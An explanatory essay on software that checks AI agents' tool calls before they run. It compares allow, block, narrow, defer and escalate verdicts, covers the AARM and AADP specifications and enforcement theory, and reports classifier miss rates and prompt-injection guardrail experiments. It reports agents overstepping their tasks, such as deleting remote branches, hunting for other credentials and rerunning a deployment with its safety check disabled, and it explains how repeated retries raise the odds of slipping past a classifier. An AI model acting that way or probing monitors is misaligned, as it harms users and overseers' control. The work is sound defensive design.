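# Narrowing, deferring or blocking the actions of AI agents

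## How an agent's action is checked before it runs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by using tools, which are functions that query a database, send an email, edit a file or transfer money. Because these functions can change things outside the conversation, some organizations put software between the model and its tools to check each proposed action before it runs. The software can simply allow or block the action. It can also narrow the action (replace it with a version that does less), defer it (hold it until a stated condition is true, then decide again) or escalate it (ask a person to approve or reject it). These three options can save useful work that would be lost if the action were blocked, but the surrounding software then has to do more than run or drop the action.

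### From proposal to effect

A language model on its own produces only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers building on its Claude models, describes tool use as a contract. The developer specifies which operations exist, the model writes a structured request for one of them, other code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation.

For example, a company's finance manager might ask an agent to share the quarterly results with an outside partner. The agent queries the sales database, gets customer records back, and proposes to email the partner a 5,000-row customer file that includes names, addresses and phone numbers alongside the sales figures. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out, such a proposal includes an identifier, the name of the tool and an input object containing the arguments, which here are the partner's address,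 a subject line and the attachment. No email is sent until the application reads the proposal and calls the mail function. The mail server then delivers the message, and the function returns a line such as "message sent" for the model to read.

An action should be checked after the model describes it and before the function is called. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a specification for software that makes such checks, Errico (2026) argues that this is the only reliable point. Earlier steps happen inside the model, where nobody can inspect them dependably, and later steps happen in outside systems that the checker does not control.

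Errico describes four ways to build a check into that gap, which differ in how much of the action they can inspect. A gateway is a proxy server that relays traffic between the agent and its tools. It requires almost no change to the agent, but it covers only tools that use the protocol it relays. If the agent ran a shell script that opened its own mail connection, the customer file would go out unchecked. Code inside the agent's own runtime can read the agent's internal state, but adding it requires changing the agent program. A monitor in the operating system's kernel is very hard to get around, but it can't distinguish an email full of customer records from any other network connection, so Errico treats it as a backstop. Anyone using an agent on another company's platform has to rely on hooks, which are scripts that the platform runs at a fixed point before each tool call.

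Errico also separates an action's output, which is whatever the tool returns to the agent, from its effect, which is the change in the outside world. An effect may be reversible or irreversible, or may set off further changes in connected systems. The email's output is a harmless confirmation, "message sent", but its effect is that personal data on thousands of customers is now on another company's server and can't be recalled. A filter that checked only outputs would not flag the email. The database query one step earlier changed nothing, but its output is what makes the email dangerous.

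### Deciding and enforcing

Access control, the older discipline of deciding who may open which file or record, splits the check into two jobs, and writers on agent security have adopted its vocabulary. The standard reference is *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), in which the industry standards body OASIS defines a language for writing access rules. In it, the decision point evaluates the policy and returns an answer, and the enforcement point requests that answer and carries it out. The verdict is the answer about one proposed action. For the finance manager's agent, the decision point could be a policy service on another machine, and the enforcement point, the only one of the two that can stop the message, could be a wrapper around the mail function.

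A verdict therefore has no effect unless something enforces it. An article from ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure information systems, describes companies that can score risk, classify data and detect anomalies, but whose workflows continue regardless because no enforcement point sits in the live path. According to the article, most enterprise deployments can log an action but not interrupt it, though this is one practitioner's judgment and the article gives no count. In such a deployment, a decision point could return "deny" for the customer file and a dashboard could show an alert, but the email would still be sent.

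A permission can also carry an obligation, which is a condition that the enforcement point must satisfy for the permission to hold. For example, a policy might let an agent send an email provided that a copy goes to the compliance archive. Under the OASIS standard, an enforcement point may grant access only if it understands the obligation and can and will carry it out. A wrapper with no connection to the archive therefore has to refuse to send the email, even though the verdict was a permit. The standard also defines "advice", which an enforcement point may safely ignore, so a policy author who needs the archive copy has to write it as an obligation.

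### Five answers to one email

If the verdict is "allow", the wrapper calls the mail function with the model's arguments unchanged, and the partner receives all 5,000 rows.

If the verdict is to block the action, the wrapper doesn't call the function, and the agent gets a refusal, with or without a reason. No personal data leaves the company, but the block also holds back the quarterly results, which the manager was entitled to send.

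Narrowing the action changes the attachment but keeps the recipient and the purpose. Software replaces the customer file with a sheet of totals before the email is sent, so the partner can read the results without learning who the customers are. This works only if someone has already written the step that turns the file into totals and has correctly judged that totals are what the manager meant.

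The system defers the email when it is missing a particular fact. For example, it may not know whether the company's contract with the partner covers customer data. It holds the email until the data owner confirms what the contract says, then evaluates the email again using that fact. The second evaluation could lead to any of the other verdicts.

Escalation sends the pending email to a person, perhaps the manager or a security officer, who approves or rejects it. A deferred email also waits on a person, but that person is the data owner, who only answers a question about a contract and doesn't need to see the email.

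### Two published lists of verdicts

There is no settled list of these responses, and two specifications from 2026 each define their own. Errico's AARM, published in February, has five verdicts. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026), published in August, defines the messages between decision points and enforcement points and has six verdicts.

| Response | AARM, February 2026 | AADP, August 2026 |
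|---|---|---|
| Allow | allow | permit; observe (for reads with no effect) |
| Block | deny | deny |
| Narrow | modify | none |
| Defer | defer | none |
| Escalate | step-up | propose |
| Rehearse with no real effect | none | dry_run |
| Answer a request already decided | none | replay |

AARM's verdicts come out of a function over two inputs, the action and the session so far:

π : (a, C) → {allow, deny, modify, step-up, defer}

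Here *a* is the proposed action, with its tool, operation, arguments and the identities behind it. *C* is the accumulated context: the user's original request, the earlier actions and their outputs, and labels for the sensitivity of the data the agent has read. Each policy has a test for whether it applies, a decision, and a priority in case several policies match. A policy whose decision is "modify" can also include a function *f* that changes *a* into *a′*. The defer verdict applies when the context is too incomplete or contradictory to justify a yes or a no.

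One of Errico's examples resembles the finance manager's email. An agent is asked to summarize third-quarter sales for the company's leadership. It queries the customer table and then tries to email an outside partner. The sample rule for such cases denies the action if the tool is email, the recipient is outside the company's domains, and the session has already touched personal data. A rule that sent totals instead would need the same three conditions and a working *f*, which is the hard part to write.

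In AADP, the enforcement point requests a decision on one action with specific argument values. If the verdict is "permit", it receives a single-use permit, performs the action and then reports the outcome exactly once. A "propose" verdict means a human must approve the action first. The remaining verdicts are "dry_run", which forbids any real effect; "observe", which allows reads; and "replay", which stops a repeated request from causing a second action.

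None of the six rewrites an action. A permit in Saha's protocol covers the action as the enforcement point submitted it. If the company's policy capped attachments at 100 rows, the request to email the customer file would be denied with the reason code "bounds", and a smaller email would need a new request. The closest thing to narrowing is an obligation called "isolate", which requires the action to run inside a sandbox or similar boundary (an enforcement point that does not recognize an obligation must not act). Isolation limits what a piece of code can reach, but it doesn't help with an email that is meant to go outside the company. AADP has no general defer verdict either, since a proposal waits only for a person's approval.

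Neither document is an adopted standard. AARM began as a specification by one author, Errico, who developed the idea at Vanta, a compliance-software company. In April 2026 Vanta donated it to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and Errico now co-chairs the working group (Errico, 2026, *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance*). The announcement listed 42 companies building in the area and three whose products had passed a conformance review, Noma Security, Runlayer and Formal. In November, the Cloud Security Alliance's page *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* still described the specification as in development. AADP is an Internet-Draft that Saha submitted as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that standardizes internet protocols. Such drafts lapse after six months, and the task force asks people to cite them only as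 work in progress. A September revision keeps the same six verdicts (Saha, 2026, *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)*). Without an adopted standard, "supports modify and defer" on a vendor's page may mean different things in different products, so a buyer would need to ask what it means in that one.

### Why two answers were enough for so long

Access-control standards offer little help with answers between permit and deny. In XACML, a rule's effect can only be "Permit" or "Deny". Evaluation can also return "NotApplicable" when no policy fits the request or "Indeterminate" when an error occurs, but OASIS defines enforcement points that reduce these results to granting or refusing access. A deny-biased enforcement point refuses access unless the result is "Permit", and a permit-biased one grants access unless the result is "Deny". The draft successor, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization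 Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), keeps the same two effects.

Newer work on the same problem has made the same choice. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) defines a common format for questions and answers between decision points and enforcement points. The only required part of each answer is a single true or false. An optional field can carry obligations or a demand for stronger authentication, but in its example of such a demand, the decision is "false". The OpenID Foundation's members adopted the specification as a standard in January by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions, according to the foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026). The July version of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a common way of connecting agents to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, which is again a yes-or-no decision.

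Access control was built around a question that could be answered with allow or deny. Saha describes an access grant as settling, before use, the standing question of whether a user may reach a resource, such as whether a clerk may open the payroll records. Two answers also suited the callers. A person who was refused could read the message, phone an administrator, wait for a signature or make a smaller request, so people handled the narrowing, deferring and escalating outside the software. When the caller was an ordinary program, a developer had already fixed the form of its requests and tested them.

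An agent writes the arguments for its own tool calls, so no developer chose the 5,000-row attachment. Saha says decision points should treat arguments as untrusted input, because they are commonly written by a language model that may be influenced by prompt injection, instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent reads. Permission to use the mail tool covers both the email with totals and the email with customer records. Judging each step alone doesn't help either, because the agent is allowed to query customer data and to email partners. Errico stresses that the breach lies in doing one after the other.

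Agents also work fast. Errico puts them at hundreds of tool calls per minute, and nobody could read every call even at a tenth of that rate. Software can keep up, since one cycle of decision and report took about half a millisecond on a single host in Saha's reference implementation. A refusal now goes back to a model, which has no administrator to phone and may compose its next attempt within seconds.

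That is a reason to build some of the office's old work into the checking system, but it does not show that a plain refusal is worse. An agent that learned why the customer file was unacceptable might well propose the totals itself on its second try, and the partner would get the same email.

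## Choosing between blocking and a milder response

Blocking is the right response when every version of an action would do harm, or when software can establish for certain that a rule forbids it. In other cases, the choice depends on how severe the effect could be, whether anyone could undo it, the decision point's confidence that the action is dangerous, and whether a safe smaller version exists. A simpler option, which needs very little new machinery, is to block the action, tell the agent why, and let it try again.

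### A procedure for assigning verdicts

When writing its policy, a team can answer most of the following questions once for each kind of action and leave the rest to the software at run time.

1. Could the action do serious or lasting damage? If it couldn't, or if someone could easily undo it, allow it and keep a record.
2. Does a rule forbid the action outright, and can software tell from the arguments and the current data that the rule applies? If so, block the action and name the rule.
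3. Is there a smaller version that would still serve the user's purpose and whose worst effect is acceptable? If someone has written and tested the step that produces it, narrow the action.
4. Does the answer turn on one missing fact that a person or a system can supply in time? If so, defer the action until the fact arrives.
5. Is the possible harm severe or irreversible, and does someone have the knowledge to judge it? If so, escalate, but sparingly, because a reviewer's attention runs out.
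6. If nothing above settles the matter, compare the expected harm with the expected cost of a false block, and block only if the harm is larger.

The finance manager's email does not pass at question 1. If the company has a flat rule against sending personal data to outsiders, the system blocks the email at question 2. If the rule has exceptions and someone has written the step that produces totals, the system narrows the email. If no one has written that step, the system defers because the contract with the partner is a missing fact.

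Real incidents divide in a similar way. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model called a classifier judges actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave five examples, adapted from an internal log, of agents doing more than their users had asked. Auto mode blocks all five. The verdicts in the table come from the six questions above, not from Anthropic.

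| What the agent tried | What decides the case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Delete remote code branches after a request to "clean up old branches" | Irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches | Narrow to local branches whose work is already merged |
| Search configuration files for other access tokens after a login error | The tokens may belong to another task, and a smaller search is no better | Block |
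| Delete the job with the most similar name after a request to "cancel my job" | One missing fact: which job the user meant | Defer until the user names the job |
| Post a script to a public sharing site to help with debugging | Hard to take back, and only the user knows if the contents are confidential | Escalate to the user |
| Repeat a failed deployment with the safety check switched off | The check has just failed, and other people share the system | Block |

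Auto mode uses fixed lists to settle question 1. Tools that only read or search run without a classifier check. Edits to project files also skip the check, because the user can review them in version control. The classifier checks all other actions, including shell commands and web requests, against more than twenty default block rules. Most of these rules concern irreversible loss, data leaving the organization, weakened security or harm to shared systems.

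### When plain blocking is right

Blocking is right when no part of an action is legitimate. For example, if an agent is searching for credentials that nobody gave it, limiting the search to half as many files doesn't make it legitimate. Blocking is also right when there is no tested way to narrow the action, because an untested rewriting step may change the action's meaning, and when no missing fact or available person could change the decision.

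Whether to give the agent a reason is a separate choice. A reason can help an honest agent find an acceptable alternative, but it can also help an attacker who has taken control of the agent work out which detail to change to get the action allowed. Refusing without a reason is therefore better suited to suspected attacks than to ordinary mistakes.

Blocking is not always the safe choice. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) warn in *AgentLTL* that stopping a multi-step transaction partway can leave a system in an inconsistent state. If an agent has already debited one account and the enforcement point then blocks the matching credit, the block causes the loss. For sequences like this, the enforcement point has to check the whole transaction before the first step runs.

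### What a false block costs

Auto mode's classifier has two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no check that is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the same input and makes the final decision. Anthropic reports that the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones. The two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and let through 17% of dangerous ones.

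These figures make it possible to work out what extra caution costs. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are dangerous.

| | Cautious first stage alone | Full pipeline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 9,950 | 845.8 | 39.8 | 806 |
| Dangerous actions caught, of 50 | 46.7 | 41.5 | 5.2 |

The cautious setting blocks about 806 more harmless actions and catches about 5.2 more dangerous ones, or 155 false blocks for each extra dangerous action caught. It is worth using only if the average harm is more than 155 times as bad as a false block.

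Suppose the system instead gives those extra flagged actions a milder response that is a tenth as bad as a block when the action is harmless and averts 80% of the harm when the action is dangerous. The added downside falls to the equivalent of about 81 false blocks and the benefit falls to about 4.2 harms averted, so the milder response is worthwhile if a harm is at least about 19 times as bad as a false block.

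A plain block can still be better than the milder response if the harm is large enough. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged action is dangerous, *H* the cost of the harm and *c* the cost of a false block. The milder response costs a fraction *k* of *c* and averts a fraction *a* of *H*. The expected costs are then:

- allow: *pH*
- block: (1 − *p*)*c*
- milder response: (1 − *p*)*kc* + *p*(1 − *a*)*H*

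The milder response beats allowing the action when *H*/*c* exceeds (*k*/*a*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*. Blocking beats the milder response when *H*/*c* exceeds ((1 − *k*)/(1 − *a*)) × (1 − *p*)/*p*. For the actions that only the cautious stage would block, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 155, so allowing is best when *H*/*c* is below about 19, the milder response is best between about 19 and 700, and blocking is best above that. The middle range exists only if *a* is larger than *k*, meaning that the share of the harm the response averts is larger than the share of the cost it imposes. A slow approval queue that catches little would not meet this condition.

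The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. Anthropic measured the two error rates on different datasets: false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and misses on 52 real actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. With 52 cases, a measured miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%, and the two settings differ by only about five missed actions. The base rate of 50 in 10,000, the tenth of the cost and the 80% are assumptions. The base rate matters most. With 5 dangerous actions in 10,000, the threshold for the cautious setting rises from 155 to about 1,560, and with 500 it falls to about 15.

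The miss rate also depends on the kind of danger. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the full pipeline missed 5.7%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that in a later test with planted, clearly dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 89% while human testers caught 13.6%. The 17% miss rate comes from a harder problem. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the classifier accepted that as permission to overwrite the project's history. Asking the user one question would have settled such a case, which is an argument for deferring when the danger is clear and the permission is vague. But deferring would only work if the classifier could be made to detect when permission is uncertain, and in these cases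 it had accepted the permission as real.

The ratio also leaves out the financial cost of a false block, which varies greatly between systems. If a false block makes an agent retry once at a cost of 10 cents, the cautious setting saves money when the average harm exceeds $15.50. If it takes ten minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour, the average harm has to exceed $1,550. Reducing the cost of false blocks can therefore help as much as making the classifier more accurate.

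### Blocking with feedback

When an enforcement point blocks with feedback, the proposed action doesn't run, the agent gets an explanation in place of the tool's result, and the checks apply again to its next proposal. Unlike narrowing, this leaves the agent to write the new version, which may not be narrower than the original.

Anthropic calls its design deny-and-continue. When the system refuses an action, it tells the agent to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and escalates to the user, or ends the process if there is no user. Anthropic says that with this design the agent only has to retry once after a false positive, and usually finds another way.

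Retries also give a dangerous action more chances to get through, which is why the limits matter. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of slipping past, an agent that tried three variants would succeed about 43% of the time, and one that tried ten about 84% of the time. The true figures are probably lower, since the same classifier is likely to give similar answers about similar commands.

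Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, has a verdict named "guide" that cancels a tool call and returns feedback. In one of its examples, a user asks for a frustrated email to a client, and the handler cancels the call with advice to take a professional tone. The agent's revised email passes a second check and is sent. Strands Agents sets no limit on such retries, so the developer has to count them and switch to a hard denial. A companion package lets policy authors choose between blocking and guidance in a rules file. According to Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit*, each rule has the effect "allow", "deny" or "steer", where "steer" redirects the agent with guidance. The software looks for a matching "deny" first, then "steer", then "allow", and denies any action that no rule matches.

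*OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard, allows a fixed number of retries. If the guardrail approves none of the agent's proposals within that limit, the run ends and counts as a failure.

#### AgentLTL's four severity levels

AgentLTL is a language for rules about the order and content of tool calls, such as "search before answering". Each rule that the software can check during a run carries one of four severity levels:

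- *Tolerate* logs a warning and lets the call run.
- *Block and warn* stops the call and returns a warning. If the agent's very next call is an exact repeat, with the same tool and the same arguments, the software treats it as a deliberate override and runs it.
- *Soft block* stops the call and returns an error, and after a set number of blocked attempts it ends the run.
- *Hard stop* ends the run at once.

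Block and warn in effect requires only that the agent confirm its own action. That may be reasonable for a rule about good procedure, which can be wrong in an unusual case, but it does not protect against an agent that is determined to act. Agents rarely insisted in the experiments. Elkoussy and Perez found that they repeated the blocked call after roughly 2.4% of about 135,000 interventions.

The experiments covered seven models on artificial arithmetic tasks, with 360 runs per model in each setting. Compliance, the weighted share of rules that a run satisfied, rose for five of the seven models under block and warn. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash it rose from 0.60 to 0.87, but it fell to 0.53 under soft block, which ended a run after three violations of the same rule. Average accuracy across the seven models was 65% with no enforcement, 67% under block and warn and 52% under soft block. Under block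 and warn, accuracy rose for only two models and fell for five, including a drop from 94% to 71% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Feedback helped models that had been breaking the rules and getting wrong answers, but it often disrupted models that had been reaching right answers by another route.

#### TRIAD's "update" decision

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIAD, a system for tasks that are partly legitimate and partly compromised. For example, an agent doing legitimate work might read a web page that contains instructions to do something else as well. In TRIAD, a trained guardrail model checks each tool call before it runs and chooses one of three responses. "Proceed" runs the call. "Refuse" makes the agent write a refusal and end the task. "Update" stops the call and adds the guardrail's written analysis to the agent's context, so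 that the agent can drop the harmful part and carry on with the rest. The guardrail then checks the new plan. After three updates without approval, the run ends without the call being made.

The main test paired 51 harmless tasks with 40 attacker instructions, planted either in the user's request or in a tool's output. Averaged over four agent models, the guardrail cut the attacker's success rate from 74.45% to 10.42% and raised the rate at which agents completed the user's own task from 28.45% to 68.60%. Long loops were rare, as 93.4% of updates led to a final decision after one revision.

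Agents completed far fewer of their users' tasks under guardrails built mainly to block. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, the earlier system ToolSafe held the attack success rate to about 10%, but the agent completed the user's task in only 1.5% of cases when the attack was in the request and 16% when it was in a tool's output. ToolSafe also gives feedback, but its hint is generic: "Perhaps you should try other safer tool calls".

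TRIAD's gain in completed tasks comes with weaker security. Sun and colleagues also ran the same framework with the guardrail model before they trained it. The untrained model refused much more often, let through only 5.5% of attacks on average, and completed 26% of tasks. Training therefore led to about 4.9 more successful attacks and about 42 more completed tasks per 100 cases. The untrained model would be the better choice only if a successful attack were more than about 8.5 times as harmful as a lost task, which is plausible for bank transfers and less so for calendar entries. Every case in this test contained an attack, so this 8.5 threshold doesn't apply to ordinary traffic.

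The gain in completed tasks also depends on the agent. GPT-5.1 already completed 70% of tasks when the attack came through a tool's output, and TRIAD raised that only to 73%, though it cut successful attacks from 27% to 11%. All four agents are older models, and agents that are better at ignoring planted instructions may gain less.

Giving an agent specific feedback need not make it use more tokens. In *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) held back code edits until the agent had looked at particular evidence, such as the functions that call the one it wanted to change, and told the agent what was still missing. On 500 programming tasks, the success rate rose by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points across four combinations of model and agent software, while the agents used 1.4% to 12.1% fewer tokens.

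### Two verdicts that raised task success

A check that can only allow or reject actions can still improve an agent's work. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested this in *Reason Less, Verify More* on 50 customer-service tasks for a simulated airline. The agent had a written policy, but its tools did not enforce it, so a well-formed request would cancel even a booking that the policy said could not be cancelled. In 78% of the agent's failures, the database ended up wrong though no tool had returned an error.

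The three researchers wrote four "gates", small programs that examine the proposed call and the current database, then allow the call or reject it with a structured reason. The gates use no language model and change no data. One checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, one checks baggage charges, one prevents changes to the number of passengers, and one requires the agent to read a record before writing to it.

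With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs in each condition. A repeat with new random seeds and three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, as the estimated share of tasks it would complete five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something. A forbidden write would have spoiled the final result, so preventing it gave the agent a chance to complete the task correctly.

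Reddy and colleagues compared each rejected call with a reference solution and found that the gates differed greatly in accuracy. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it fired, while the baggage gate was right 2 times out of 42. Under the rule above, the baggage gate's 40 false blocks and 2 correct ones are justified only if a wrong baggage entry does more than 20 times as much harm as a false block. Any team that reviews a sample of its own blocked actions can do this calculation for each rule. A rule as inaccurate as the baggage gate needs repair or a milder response.

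The cancellation gate also worked in a task where the user gave false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbade. Agents with gates handled the task correctly in 16 of 16 runs, compared with at most 1 of 16 without gates, because the gate checked the booking record rather than the user's claims.

There are several reasons not to expect the same gain elsewhere. The researchers wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the same set of tasks. In a retail simulation whose tools already enforced their own rules, gates brought no improvement. With the newer GPT-5.2 as the agent, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that smaller test. Since each rejection came with a reason, the experiment can't separate the effect of the block from that of the feedback. The gates also fail open, so if a gate crashes, the call runs anyway. That avoids new false blocks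 in an experiment, but it would be a poor default for a payment system.

### The case for keeping only two verdicts

The airline result supports a simple design in which software either allows an action or blocks it with a reason, and the agent decides what to do next. This design is easier to verify because a tester can propose a forbidden action and confirm that the tool didn't run. To test a narrowing rule, someone must also check that the changed action is safe and still does what the user wanted. A deferral adds stored state, a condition and a second decision to test.

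A system with more verdicts can fail in more ways. For example, the enforcement point may not carry out a verdict, in which case the original action runs. Strands Agents publishes a grid of its verdicts against the five points in a run where a handler can return them. Excluding "proceed", 7 of the 20 combinations do nothing except produce a warning. A request for human confirmation, for instance, works only before a tool call. Systems with several verdicts also need an order of precedence for rules that conflict, and the same name can have opposite effects in different systems. In *Steering*, a feature of Oracle's agent toolkit, "GUIDE" lets the tool call go through and adds a note for the agent to read, whereas in Strands it stops the call. If a developer moved from Strands to Oracle and kept the word, emails that Strands had stopped would be sent.

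But a system that can only allow or block an action leaves the agent to find the smaller action or the missing fact, and sometimes the agent can't. In one airline task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts. If nobody knows what a contract allows, an agent can't find out by rewording an email. And if an attacker is influencing the agent, its next proposal may be smaller only in ways that don't matter, whereas software that replaces the customer file with totals controls exactly what leaves the company.

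Some extra verdicts are also harder to enforce than others. TRIAD's "update" and "refuse" both stop the tool call and differ only in what the agent may do next, so an enforcement point that can already block reliably can support "update" with little added risk. Narrowing, deferring and escalating require the enforcement point to do much more, but a system need not offer them for every tool. A sensible starting point is to respond to disallowed calls to any tool with a block, a reason and a retry limit. Designers can then add another verdict for a particular tool once its records repeatedly show the same kind of false block with the same remedy.

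## What rewriting and holding actions can guarantee that stopping cannot

A block with a reason and a retry limit can enforce many rules, but there are some it can't enforce, however accurate the decision point is. For example, a company might require an entry in the payment log after every payment an agent makes. Blocking can't guarantee this, because the payment must be allowed or blocked before anyone knows whether the entry will follow. Software that holds the payment until the entry appears, and then releases both, can guarantee it under certain conditions. Runtime enforcement is the study of which rules an enforcer can uphold, given what it can do to a running program.

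### What halting can enforce

In the theory, a run of a program is called an execution and is described as a sequence of actions, such as read, pay, log. A policy separates acceptable executions from unacceptable ones. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which policies an enforcer can uphold if it sees each action just before it happens and can respond only by halting the program. These are all safety properties, meaning policies requiring that nothing bad ever happens.

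A policy is a safety property if no later action can repair a sequence that has violated it. Formally, let P(σ) mean "the sequence σ is acceptable". Then P is a safety property if, whenever P(σ) is false, P(σ′) is also false for every longer sequence σ′ that begins with σ.

In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The enforcer needs two states. It allows everything in the first until the program reads a file, then moves to the second, where it blocks only sends. Errico's rule against emailing outsiders after a session has touched personal data has the same form.

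The logging rule doesn't meet the condition, since "pay" alone is unacceptable but "pay, log" is acceptable. If an enforcer that can only halt lets the payment through and the agent then stops, the payment stays unlogged. If it halts the agent before the payment, it may cut off a run in which the log entry would have followed. For the same reason, Schneider notes, an enforcer can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver.

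Schneider considers an enforcer that notifies the program of a forbidden step so that the program can try another, and concludes that this would not change which policies can be enforced. Such feedback can still help agents finish more tasks.

Even enforcers with more powers cannot enforce some policies, because no single execution reveals a violation. Whether an email leaks information about a customer depends on whether the email would have been different if the customer's record had been different, so a test has to compare several possible executions. Schneider points out that monitors meant to prevent such leaks enforce a stricter policy. Errico's rule, for example, would also stop an email that contained only harmless totals.

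### Adding the power to suppress and insert

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) calls an enforcer like Schneider's a "truncation automaton" and defines a stronger one, the edit automaton. (An automaton is an abstract machine that moves between states as it reads its input.) An edit automaton can halt the program, but it can also suppress a single action or insert actions the program never proposed.

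It has a set of states Q, a starting state q₀ and three functions, δ, ω and γ. When the program proposes action *a* and the automaton is in state *q*, one of four things happens:

- If δ(*a*, *q*) = *q*′ and ω(*a*, *q*) = +, the automaton releases *a* and moves to *q*′.
- If δ(*a*, *q*) = *q*′ and ω(*a*, *q*) = −, it suppresses *a* and moves to *q*′.
- If γ(*a*, *q*) = (τ, *q*′), it releases the sequence of actions τ, moves to *q*′ and looks at *a* again.
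- If neither δ nor γ has a value for *a* and *q*, it halts the program.

The functions δ and γ never both have a value for the same pair, so the next step is always unambiguous.

Suppose a log entry must come directly after each payment. An edit automaton that enforces this rule needs three states. In the state "clear", it suppresses a payment and moves to "held", and it releases any other action. In "held", if the agent proposes a log entry, the automaton inserts the missing payment and moves to "paid". If the agent proposes anything else, the automaton halts it. In "paid", it releases the log entry and returns to "clear". The table shows each step for an agent that proposes read, pay, log, pay, read.

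| Proposed action | State before | Step | Released | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read | clear | release | read | clear |
| pay | clear | suppress | nothing | held |
| log | held | insert the payment, keep the entry for another look | pay | paid |
| log (same entry) | paid | release | log | clear |
| pay | clear | suppress | nothing | held |
| read | held | halt | nothing | halted |

The actions that take effect are read, pay, log. The second payment never goes out, because its log entry did not follow.

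The responses between allow and block also use suppression, insertion or both. Narrowing suppresses an action and inserts a smaller one in its place. Deferring suppresses an action and may insert it later. An obligation, such as sending a copy of an email to the archive, is an inserted action.

### Soundness, transparency and delay

Ligatti and colleagues require an enforcer to be sound and transparent. Soundness means that its output always obeys the policy. Transparency means that a sequence which already obeys the policy keeps its meaning after passing through the enforcer. Soundness alone is a weak requirement, because an enforcer that never releases anything is sound for every policy. The payment automaton is sound because it never releases a payment without its log entry, and transparent because it outputs a valid run, such as read, pay, log, unchanged.

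The designer has to decide when two sequences of actions have the same meaning. The rule can require the sequences to be identical, or it can allow some differences, such as closing a file twice instead of once or opening two files in a different order. This choice affects what an enforcer can do. For example, if a plain login followed by a secure login is equivalent to the secure login alone, an enforcer can require secure logins by suppressing plain ones, without changing the meaning of any acceptable run.

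Most of the extra power comes from delay. Ligatti and colleagues proved that if an edit automaton has to release each action of an acceptable sequence before the next one arrives, it can enforce only safety properties, just like a truncation automaton. The automaton has to change an unacceptable sequence at some point, and if a later action would have made that sequence acceptable, it has already altered a sequence it should have left unchanged.

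An edit automaton that is allowed to delay actions can enforce any policy that software can test on finite sequences. It holds actions until the sequence so far is acceptable, then releases them. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) describes a further condition for programs that never stop. Every acceptable run must keep reaching points where the sequence so far is acceptable, so that the automaton eventually releases the actions it holds.

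These results assume that the program might propose any sequence of actions. An enforcer can sometimes do more if other software has already ruled out some sequences, as a shield does by restricting an agent's choices in advance. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a tool has modified every program to close its files before exiting. Even a truncation automaton can then let a program open a file, because the program is certain to close it.

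### How much an enforcer may change

Transparency applies only to acceptable sequences of actions, so when a sequence is unacceptable, the enforcer only has to meet the soundness requirement by outputting an acceptable one. If the finance manager's agent tries to email the customer file, an enforcer could send totals instead, send a blank email, or drop the email and everything after it, and all three would be sound and transparent.

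Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, found this gap when they tried, as an exercise, to prove that an automaton from the paper by Ligatti and colleagues enforced its policy. The policy concerns a market where customers must pay for the apples they take, either before or after taking them. Bielova and Massacci compared the automaton Ligatti and colleagues had drawn with the one their general proof constructs for the same policy.

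| Customer's actions | Output of the drawn automaton | Output of the constructed automaton |
|---|---|---|
| pay for 1, take 1 | take 1, pay for 1 | pay for 1, take 1 |
| take 1, pay for 2, take 2 | warning | nothing |
| take 1, browse, pay for 2, take 2 | warning, take 2, pay for 2 | nothing |
| pay for 1, browse, pay for 2, take 2, browse | browse, warning | nothing |

Both automata let the honest customer in the first row buy an apple, but they treat the other customers differently. The customer in the third row takes one apple without paying and later pays properly for two. The drawn automaton issues a warning and lets the second purchase through, while the constructed one holds everything forever because no later action can make the whole sequence acceptable.

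One answer is to restrict what can be output. Bielova and Massacci define a class of "Ligatti automata", which release only the longest acceptable beginning of the program's own sequence of actions. This makes the output predictable, but a single bad step blocks everything after it. It also rules out narrowing, since a narrowed action is one the program never proposed.

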